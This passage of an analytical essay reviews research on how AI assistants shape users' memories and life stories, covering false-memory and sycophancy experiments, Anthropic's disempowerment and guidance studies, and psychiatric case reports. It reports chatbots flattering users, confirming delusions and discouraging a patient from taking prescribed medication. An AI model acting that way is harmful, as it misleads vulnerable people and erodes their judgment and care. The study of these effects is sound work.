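Each model then answered a question, and the researchers measured how often it left out information that mattered for the decision. Adding the remark to the earlier chat raised this rate by 8 percentage points in DeepSeek and 4 in Haiku, but made no statistically significant difference in the other three models. In Gemini, an earlier chat without the remark was enough to raise the rate from 16% to 27%. So Ruth's assistant might realistically record, after two bad evenings, that she dreaded the book, but it is less certain that the note would change its advice about the flat.

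### Telling a story to suit the listener

In a 1978 experiment on how retelling changes memory, Higgins and Rholes had people read a short essay about a man whose behaviour could look good or bad. Participants learned that a listener liked or disliked the man, then described him so that the listener could work out who he was. They gave kinder descriptions to a listener who liked him. They later remembered the essay itself with the same slant, even after two weeks. Psychologists call this the "saying is believing" effect. It disappeared when people expected to describe the man but never did, so knowing the listener's opinion wasn't enough to cause it.

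Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, ran three experiments to find out why people's memories shift towards the slanted descriptions they give a listener. In one, participants described a man and then learned whether the listener had identified him. Their memories shifted towards what they had said only if the listener had succeeded, although they had slanted their descriptions before they knew the result. The effect appeared with listeners from the participants' own group but not with outsiders, and this difference depended on how far participants trusted the listener's judgment of other people. Echterhoff and colleagues conclude that people come to believe a slanted account when they feel they share it with someone reliable.

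This partly supports Strawson's claim that retelling leads people away from the truth, but telling a slanted story didn't distort memory by itself. The listener's response mattered too. Ruth's assistant answers nearly everything she tells it as though it has understood her, so it probably resembles the listener who succeeded, but that doesn't mean she trusts its judgment of people.

Most people tell their stories to more than one listener. *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences* (Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins, 2022) gave speakers two audiences with opposite opinions of the same person. The speakers adapted their message to each audience, but their later recall leaned only towards the one with whom they had come to share a view. Ruth might defend the book to her editor and complain about it to her assistant, then remember the year mainly as she had told it to one of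 them. *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel* (Liang, Lin and Souma, 2021) found that people also adapt to a large audience if they see it as a unit and trust its judgment, and that their own impressions then shift with the message.

The medium may also affect how much retelling changes memory. *The Influence of Communication Modality on the "Saying-Is-Believing" Effect* (Yin and Liu, 2025) compared online with face-to-face communication in China. Speakers' descriptions and memories of a person shifted more online when the listener disliked that person, and more face to face when the listener liked them. If typing to an AI has the same effect, people could absorb a discouraging theme, such as "stepping back from commitment", more easily than an encouraging one.

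All of this research concerns somebody else's character, usually that of a stranger the participants had only just read about. Echterhoff and colleagues point out that participants hadn't formed an opinion of the stranger before they learned the listener's. Ruth has had sixteen years to form opinions about her book. But the effect also seems to need some uncertainty. Ruth knows how many drafts she has written but is unsure what the book means to her, so a listener would probably find it easier to influence her interpretation of those years than her memory of what happened in them.

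### Adding to what someone remembers

Listeners can also lead a person to remember things that never happened. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments on people's memories of their own childhoods. In the best known, 25% of participants reported a false memory of getting lost in a shopping mall, and a larger replication found 35%. A combined analysis of eight such studies, with 423 participants, found that 30.4% formed a false memory and another 23% accepted the suggested event to some degree. The rate of false memories rose to 46.1% when the suggestion included details about the person and asked her to imagine the event, without showing her a photograph of it. An assistant with years of notes about a person would have many such details to include.

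Chan and colleagues then tested a chatbot. They showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute video of an armed robbery and randomly assigned them to four groups. A control group went straight to a memory test. The other three groups first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One group answered them in a survey, one with a scripted chatbot, and one with a chatbot that used a language model. One misleading question implied that the robbers had arrived by car, though they had come on foot. The researchers instructed the language model to agree with people's answers, so it praised those who accepted the car and added details about it. The table gives the average number of false memories, out of five.

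| | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Survey | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Language model that agreed | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The two chatbots asked the same questions, so the difference between them suggests that agreement added about half a false memory per person. The false memories didn't fade over the week, but the gap between the language model group and the control group shrank by about a third because people in the control group began to make the same mistakes unaided. At first, participants who had talked to the language model were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group, and they were still more confident a week later.

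Ruth knows her own life much better than the participants knew a short video, and her assistant told her nothing false. The experiment is more relevant to an assistant that makes a mistake. If it wrongly said that she had refused the September job outright, and she absent-mindedly agreed, praise for her honesty might entrench the error in her memory.

### Forgetting whose idea it was

Language models can change opinions as well as memories. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that writing with an opinionated language model could influence users' views. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested whether people later remember what came from the AI and what came from themselves.

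In one experiment, 184 people came up with ideas about problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence explaining each idea. They did each part either alone or with a chatbot, so some explained an AI's idea themselves and some had the AI explain theirs. A week later they had to say where each idea and each sentence had come from. Compared with when people did both parts alone, the odds of correctly naming an idea's source were 86% lower if the idea was theirs and the AI had explained it, and 95% lower if the idea was the AI's and they had explained it. People identified sources better when they used the AI for both parts than when they used it for only one, but still worse than when they worked alone.

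Odds can make a difference look larger than it is. If someone would be right about her own unaided ideas 95% of the time, cutting her odds of being right by 95% would lower her accuracy to about 49%. That is still a large drop, and participants didn't fully notice it. They overestimated their accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

The most confusing combination was very close to what happened to Ruth. The assistant supplied "stepping back from commitment", and she spent the autumn explaining it with examples from her own life. An audit of her themes should therefore use the original conversations rather than her memory of who mentioned each one first. But participants produced forty ideas in one sitting and had little reason to care about any of them. People may remember much better who first told them something upsetting about themselves.

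### Hearing that you were right

An assistant can also influence someone just by approving of what she has done. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models included GPT-4o and others that companies have since replaced. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

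The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Each compared AI replies that affirmed the person's behaviour with replies that criticised it. In two experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a language model for eight turns. Participants then rated how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The last two columns give the average rating after affirmation minus the average after criticism, on a seven-point scale.

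| Conflict | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined, with a reply said to be from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect was smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people are harder to sway about their own lives, though the use of a live chat instead of a single reply could also explain the difference. The effect appeared in letters to the other person as well as in ratings. Of the participants the AI had criticised, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those it had affirmed.

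The experiments had no neutral group because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The AI's verdict made a difference, but the study can't show how much of that difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Some people may have felt more in the wrong after talking to the critical model than before.

A warm tone did not significantly change how people judged their own conduct, which supports separating warmth from agreement in the safeguards for Ruth. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made no significant difference either, so labelling a theme as the assistant's may do little to weaken its influence. The label would still help Ruth trace a phrase whose source she had forgotten.

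Participants also rated the affirming replies as better, trusted the AI more after receiving them and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Some called the AI "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. In the retelling experiments, trust in the listener affected whether a slanted account changed the speaker's memory. An AI assistant could gain that trust by agreeing with the user, but nobody appears to have tested the two effects together.

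The affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Someone who discussed all her quarrels with such an assistant might gradually come to see herself as a person others treat badly. Cheng and colleagues measured only how people judged one conflict, right after one exchange.

### Adopting an AI's account of oneself

The study closest to Ruth's year is *Co-Constructing Meaning with Large Language Models* (Fan and Liu, 2025), in which 16 adults in China with mild to moderate distress talked to Baidu's Ernie Bot twice a week for four weeks about whatever was troubling them. The chatbot had instructions to be supportive and encourage reflection. Participants gradually began to talk like it, and the overlap between their words and the chatbot's rose from 14.8% in the first week to 31.6% in the fourth. Their average number of references to its earlier statements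 rose from 1.2 to 3.3. In the last week, a quarter of them wrote that it had given them a new way to describe a problem, such as treating a conflict at work as a chance to practise assertiveness. Their average score on a scale of how people make sense of difficult events rose from 23.8 to 28.4, an effect size of 0.76 (Cohen's d).

Fan and Liu describe no control group, so the chatbot may not have caused these changes. People who join a study while distressed often feel better a few weeks later anyway. Participants also kept a diary, and one said that "just typing about my worries" had forced them to organise their thoughts. Writing in a notebook might have had the same effect. Some of the shared vocabulary may have come from the chatbot copying its users. People who found it more empathic tended to share more of its language, but with only 16 people, the reported correlation of 0.44 is statistically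 significant only in a one-sided test.

The paper is also inconsistent about when participants completed the scale a second time. One passage says week 4 and another says week 6, after two weeks without the chatbot. The second measurement would show that the change outlasted the conversations only if it took place in week 6.

In *Rewriting the Self*, by contrast, participants immediately noticed that the AI's account wasn't quite theirs. The 28 participants, nearly all graduate students, wrote about a stressful experience and then read a more constructive first-person version by GPT-4o. On five-point scales, they rated the new version closer to the person they wanted to be (up 0.61 on average), but less true to who they were now (down 1.29) and less their own (down 1.93). Some loss of ownership is inevitable when someone else rewrites a text. One woman complained that the AI had given her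 story a happy ending and removed "all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". Even so, three-quarters of participants reported less intense emotions afterwards.

That study also lacked a control group, and each session lasted about an hour. Its participants could still compare the two versions. If Zindulka and colleagues' finding also applies to personal stories, the participants might have been less sure a week later which sentences they had written, especially if they had reworded the AI's suggestions.

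In *The House with a Million Windows*, Kommers, Hemment and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring a change in narrative identity. In their interactive fiction software, a user tells a troubling true story to a gatekeeper, reads three AI versions of it in the style of well-known works such as *Pride and Prejudice*, and then retells it in her own words. Forty people did this once, and the whole study took a median of 52 minutes. Their average score on a narrative identity questionnaire rose from 4.55 to 4.75, a small but fairly consistent increase (an effect size of 0.67 relative to how much the changes varied between people).

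Again, there was no control group, so telling the story twice might have raised the scores even without the AI. The questionnaire measures how strongly people rely on stories to understand themselves, so it can't show whether their stories changed. For Iris, who doesn't want a life story, a higher score might not be a benefit.

The design does offer some encouragement for giving Ruth rival tellings, since users see several versions and have to write their own. Ten experts in AI and narrative also tried the software. One said the AI versions had helped them find their own voice, perhaps in opposition to the famous authors.

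*Future You* (2025) also surveyed people before and after a conversation, in this case with an AI version of their future selves. It measured how connected they felt to those selves, which is closer to Parfit's concern than to Schechtman's. No published randomised study appears to have measured narrative identity before and after people used AI.

### Whether small shifts add up

Most of these experiments involve a single session, whereas Ruth talked to her assistant perhaps 150 times in a year. Whether a small influence matters over that period depends largely on how quickly it fades. Suppose each conversation moves her view of herself by a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, which she would hardly notice. If half of the accumulated shift fades before the next conversation, the total never exceeds 0.2. If only a tenth of it fades, the total approaches one point, about as large as the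 difference Cheng and colleagues found in their live chats.

Measuring people straight after one conversation can't show whether the effect fades. Limited evidence from later measurements suggests that some effects last. The false memories of the robbery were still present after a week, and the slanted memories in the 1978 experiment after two. Cheng and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. None of these findings concerns how people see their own lives. The effects of repeated conversations also may not simply add up. Ruth might get bored with the assistant's theme or hear a better one from her sister, or the assistant's notes might make each conversation more influential than the last.

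Longer randomised trials are possible. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) compared different chatbot voices, including one that expressed its feelings openly and one that stayed formal and composed. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, some about personal matters and others about impersonal topics or anything they liked. Before and after, they said whether they would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal issues. According to the paper, AI emotional support shifts such preferences even when people haven't chosen it. Someone who takes more of her troubles to an AI may hear fewer accounts of herself from other people, but the trial didn't track the stories participants told about their lives.

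A trial testing whether an assistant changes people's life stories would probably need to last at least a year. Researchers could randomly assign people to an assistant that remembers past conversations, the same assistant without memory, or a diary. They could interview everyone about their lives at the start and the end, and ask raters who don't know which group each person was in to compare the two accounts. Another interview, some months after people stopped using the assistant, would show whether they went back to their earlier stories. The researchers would only need to switch off the assistant's memory for some people. They wouldn't have to deliberately push anyone towards giving up a book or leaving a partner, which would be wrong.

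## What conversation logs, interviews and case reports show

Nobody has yet run a trial like that, but millions of people already discuss their lives with AI assistants. Companies keep logs of some of these conversations, researchers interview users, and psychiatrists write case reports on patients whose conversations with a chatbot became part of an illness. These records come from real life instead of laboratory tasks, but nobody randomly assigned people to use an assistant or go without one.

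### How often people ask about their own lives

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, is based on a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. In about 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. Of these requests, 27% concerned health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance.

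An earlier study by Anthropic classed 2.9% of conversations as affective, meaning that people turned to Claude for emotional or personal needs. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. The two studies counted different things, so they don't show that personal use has doubled. Neither study measured how often people talk about their life stories. Ruth is asking for guidance when she asks what to do with her savings, but her assistant took most of its notes from evenings when she only complained about the book.

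Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It was sycophantic more often when users pushed back (18%) than when they didn't (9%). Claude is therefore more likely to agree with someone's version of a quarrel if she insists on it.

Anthropic used these findings to train newer models, then tested them by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, though Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data. For example, one user asked whether their messages came across as clingy or anxious. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had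 kept mentioning anxious thoughts while talking to it. This answer is more honest, but it also interprets the user, which assistants may do more often as they become less sycophantic.

In 22% of the conversations, people mentioned looking for support elsewhere, such as from friends or professionals. The others may have done so without mentioning it. Anthropic points out that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

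### The disempowerment study

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that the assistant might be taking over its users' judgment. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

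Anthropic's summary of the study gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might wrongly convince them that they are unsuited to other work. They might start to care more about pay and titles than about the creative fulfilment they really value. Or Claude might write a cover letter that leaves out their real motives, and they might send it unchanged.

A transcript rarely shows what someone's real values are, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a patient's relationship with a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about her own health. The potential is there even if the doctor always acts as the patient would want.

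Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. The frequencies in the table are shares of all conversations.

| Potential distortion | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI supports questionable beliefs or doesn't challenge a misperception (1 in 245) | The AI confirms delusions or invents information (1 in 1,300) |
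| Values | The user regularly asks the AI to judge right and wrong, or whether they are a good person (1 in 210) | The user systematically hands moral judgment to the AI (1 in 2,100) |
| Actions | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions (1 in 113) | The user delegates many decisions in different areas of life (1 in 6,000) |

Each severe kind occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. If no conversation showed more than one kind, the combined rate would be about 1 in 700.

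The averages are low partly because people often use Claude for technical work. About 40% of conversations involved software development, where moderate or severe potential was rare. The rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% in those about health or about society and culture. For an assistant used mainly to discuss Ruth's life, 8% is probably a better guide than the overall average, although most of these cases were moderate.

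When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing too readily with what the user already thought. It rarely made things up. The beliefs were most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling, but many were about the user's own identity and abilities. In one group of severe cases, users claimed to be prophets or chosen ones, Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED", and the users built on each reply with more elaborate accounts of themselves. Most conversations that risked distorting beliefs escalated in this way. When users asked for moral verdicts or scripts, the risk usually stayed about the same throughout the conversation.

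### Why potential isn't harm

A conversation could get a high rating for potential distortion of actions even if no one came to harm. For example, a man might think for months about leaving his partner, decide entirely on his own, and then ask Claude for the exact words to use at every step.

A low rating doesn't mean that nothing happened either, because Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately and couldn't follow a theme from June to December. A rater who saw only the conversation in which Ruth complained about her editor would read one mild question about whether she was stepping back again, and would have little reason to suspect that the assistant had been building up this idea for months.

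Rates per conversation also can't show how many people are affected. If every conversation had the same independent 1 in 1,300 chance of showing severe potential for belief distortion, someone who had 150 conversations in a year would have about an 11% chance of at least one such conversation. But the conversations with severe potential probably cluster among certain users. Severe potential was more common when users were in crisis, emotionally attached to Claude or dependent on it. In about a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence, the user's other sources of support had collapsed, so there may have been few people left to offer a different account of the user's life.

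Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real, and found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. Some users regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and some of them wrote, "It wasn't me." Nobody doubted who had sent the messages, so these users were answering the characterization question by saying that the words weren't their own.

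A separate sample covered more than 500,000 conversations in which users had given Claude's replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favourably than average, for each of the three kinds. Ratings were below average where there were signs that Claude had actually distorted someone's values or actions, partly because the researchers counted expressions of regret among those signs. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave better ratings than average. One would expect this if people can't easily notice that an assistant has misled them, which is also why Ruth's approval proved so little.

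The ratings could affect future models too, because companies use people's preferences in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for being helpful, honest and harmless. They gave it replies to 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest didn't greatly change the share that were disempowering, so the scores didn't reflect users' apparent preference for such replies, but they didn't counteract it either.

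In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people discussed can't fully explain the increase. Different people may have been giving feedback, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, but the researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

### The developer's role in the study

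Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and Sharma designed and carried out all the experimental analysis. The other two authors supervised the project and listed affiliations outside the company. Anthropic's models took part in the conversations and also filtered, rated and summarised them. Outsiders can't check the ratings because the conversations are withheld to protect users' privacy.

Over 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of the human ratings. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases. The filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. The researchers say their results aren't precise estimates.

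Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?* even though its findings reflect badly on Claude, and the researchers released their prompts so others could repeat the analysis on other assistants. ICML, a major machine-learning conference, lists the paper for 2026. Anthropic's involvement matters most for how it interprets the findings. The company says the problem comes from people voluntarily giving up their judgment while Claude goes along with it, not from Claude pushing them. But the study defined potential distortion of values and actions largely by what users hand over to the AI, so it was bound to find mostly users who took an active part. It would have had trouble detecting cases where the assistant supplied a theme the user hadn't requested.

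### What users say about it

Kvietkute and Ness interviewed sixteen young adults in Norway for *Encountering Generative AI* (2025), a preprint that hadn't yet gone through peer review. They draw on Ricoeur's account of the narrative self and on Michel Foucault's idea of "technologies of the self", the practices by which people work on who they are. Their subject is how ChatGPT takes part in the way people reason about their own lives, so they come closer to the question of self-narrative than the usage studies do. They describe four tensions, which Ruth's case can illustrate:

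- Instrumental efficiency and existential meaning. An assistant could help Ruth decide about the flat in ten minutes, but she may need to struggle with the decision to find out what the book means to her.
- Algorithmic scaffolding and relational displacement. The assistant gives her thoughts some structure at midnight, and she may stop ringing her sister.
- Narrative depth and epistemic superficiality. The assistant's account of her life can sound profound even though it rests on a few notes.
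- Augmented agency and deliberative outsourcing. She can weigh more options with the assistant's help, or she can let it do the weighing.

In each pair, the benefit and the danger can come from the same conversation. A log might contain a long, thoughtful exchange about Ruth's book without showing whether she rang her sister afterwards, whereas an interviewer could ask her. But sixteen interviews can't show how many users feel these tensions, and people can describe only the influence they have noticed.

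Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, studied a more playful use of AI, in which people create characters on Character.AI and act out scenes with them. The researchers collected the top-ranking posts and their comments from the service's main Reddit forum between October 2022 and March 2025, and used a language model to help find themes in 22,374 discussions. People used the service for company and out of interest in fictional worlds, among other reasons, and reported outcomes including attachment and embarrassment.

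Ma and colleagues found that users were both performers and directors, playing a part in the scene while shaping the AI character and correcting it when it behaved out of character. The researchers call the result a "socio-emotional sandbox", where people can try out social roles. Mia, for example, could practise telling her partner that she wants to keep her own salary. This supports Leuenberger's view that companions can let people safely explore who they might be. It also suggests that a user can have much more control over an AI co-author than Ruth had, at least when both treat the story as fiction.

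However, Ma and colleagues use "identity" interchangeably with "character" and "persona". Someone who plays a wizard for two hours hasn't necessarily changed how she understands her own life. Popular posts on a public forum also over-represent experiences that other users find entertaining and people who like to discuss the service.

Roleplay and real life aren't always easy to tell apart. Sharma and colleagues describe severely attached users who kept "memory files" recording anniversaries and a shared history with an AI partner. In more than half of these cases, the users said the relationship was real and not roleplay. They were deliberately writing a shared past with the software and wanted to keep it.

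### Delusions that developed in conversation

Clinical case reports describe the most serious outcomes. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) report the case of Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder but no history of psychosis or mania. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. After losing a lot of sleep while on call, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

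She spent another sleepless night giving the chatbot details about her brother and urging it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness wasn't possible. But it listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it told her she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something". Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Her delusions cleared with treatment, and she went home after a week.

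Pierre and colleagues could read the chat logs, so they have good evidence of what the chatbot wrote and how the woman's belief grew during the conversation. They conclude that the chatbot helped her delusions form, rather than merely featuring in them as a television might. But the logs can't show whether she would have become ill without the chatbot. She was also taking a prescription stimulant, had barely slept and described herself as prone to magical thinking. A psychiatrist not involved in the case told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause.

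Ms. A's psychosis returned three months later. Doctors have stronger evidence that a drug caused a reaction if the reaction returns when the patient takes the drug again. Ms. A was using ChatGPT again, but she had also stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep while travelling, so it is hard to tell whether ChatGPT contributed to the relapse. She was now using a newer model, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and this time the delusions arose largely without its encouragement. That makes it more likely that she was vulnerable to psychosis anyway, but it doesn't show that the earlier model was harmless.

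This uncertainty affects what to call the condition. Pierre prefers "AI-associated psychosis" to the popular "AI psychosis", according to *"You're not crazy," the chatbot reassured the young woman* (2026), an article from UCSF, where he works. The longer name doesn't imply that AI was the cause.

### An illness retold as an awakening

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case in which the chatbot played a larger part in the patient's story. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history took a large amount of psilocybin at an event, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He talked at length to GPT-4o, which he said was helping him make sense of the experience.

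He believed that he was having a spiritual awakening, and the chatbot developed the idea with him. It told him his brain was "finally unboxed" and called what was happening a "co-authored spiritual awakening experience". When he asked why he was in hospital, it replied that others could easily mistake the intensity of his experience for a mental health crisis. It gave some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he cited its advice when he refused the drug.

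The chatbot's answer about the hospital is particularly worrying because it gave him a reason to dismiss everyone who disagreed with his story. He later wrote that he had ignored all advice from his family, friends and doctors, and that the conversation never had to end because "the computer can always reply". For a while he apparently couldn't notice or undo the chatbot's influence, which is part of what capture means. It is less clear that the chatbot largely determined his story. He began the conversation by asking how mushrooms could "unleash" his potential, so much of the story may have been his from the start.

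He improved over several weeks of treatment, during which he didn't use ChatGPT, and came to describe the episode as a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". This new self-narrative seems much better than the old one. But his doctors had taught him about the limits of AI health information by then, so he didn't reach his view of the chatbot's role entirely on his own. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

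In other cases, the order of events makes it more or less plausible that a chatbot contributed to the symptoms. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He began spending most evenings with an AI only after his diagnosis, so it can't have caused his first symptoms, though it might have affected his recovery. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chat log began three months before she reached hospital. The chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever, a fast heartbeat and fluctuating confusion, and she hadn't slept for a week, so her doctors investigated physical causes extensively.

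### How common such cases are

Case reports can't show how often something happens, because doctors write up what surprises them. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues instead searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at one American medical centre between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013% of the total) with a psychotic disorder whose notes described chatbot use that made their psychosis worse. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode.

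The researchers sorted these 28 cases by the chatbot's role. In 18 it amplified existing symptoms, in 6 it became the subject of delusions, and in 3 it set off symptoms in someone previously healthy. One case fitted none of the categories. No cases fell into the remaining category, "coauthor", in which the chatbot develops a harmful narrative with the patient through repeated dialogue.

That result is weak evidence for reassurance about AI co-authors, because Bergson and colleagues read doctors' notes rather than chat logs. A note might record that ChatGPT had agreed with a patient's delusion, which would look like amplification, without recording who first suggested each part of it. Shah and Morrin could describe a co-written awakening only because their patient gave them the conversation. The count also depends on doctors asking about chatbots and writing down the answers, so the true number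 may be higher.

Bergson and colleagues say their figure agrees with OpenAI's report that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the comparison is of little use because the two figures measure such different things. OpenAI counted users who showed possible signs of such an emergency, whatever the cause, while Bergson and colleagues counted patients whose notes linked their worsening psychosis to a chatbot. Neither figure is an estimate of how many people AI has made psychotic.

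### How Ruth's year would look in these records

Ruth isn't deluded and has no reason to see a psychiatrist, so her year would never appear in a case report. Her conversations would be in the provider's logs, and if Sharma and colleagues' method flagged any of them, it would most likely be the one where she asked what to do with her savings. The logs wouldn't show that she put the manuscript in a box unless she mentioned it.

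An interviewer could find out about the manuscript and ask Ruth what giving it up meant to her. But in December she would probably say that the assistant had helped her see herself clearly. People in Zindulka and colleagues' experiment often forgot which ideas were the AI's. If Ruth had forgotten that "stepping back from commitment" came from the assistant, she would present it as her own discovery, and an interviewer without the logs would have no reason to doubt her.

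So the shortage of documented cases like Ruth's is weak evidence of how common they are. Researchers would be more likely to find them if the people in a year-long trial with interviews also shared their conversations. Sharma and colleagues already recommend interviewing users and following them across conversations, Anthropic wants to contact people after they have received guidance, and Bergson and colleagues want future clinical studies to include chat logs. A study that combined these methods could trace a theme from the assistant's first use of it to a user's decision months later. But people willing to let strangers read a year of their private conversations may differ from those who aren't.
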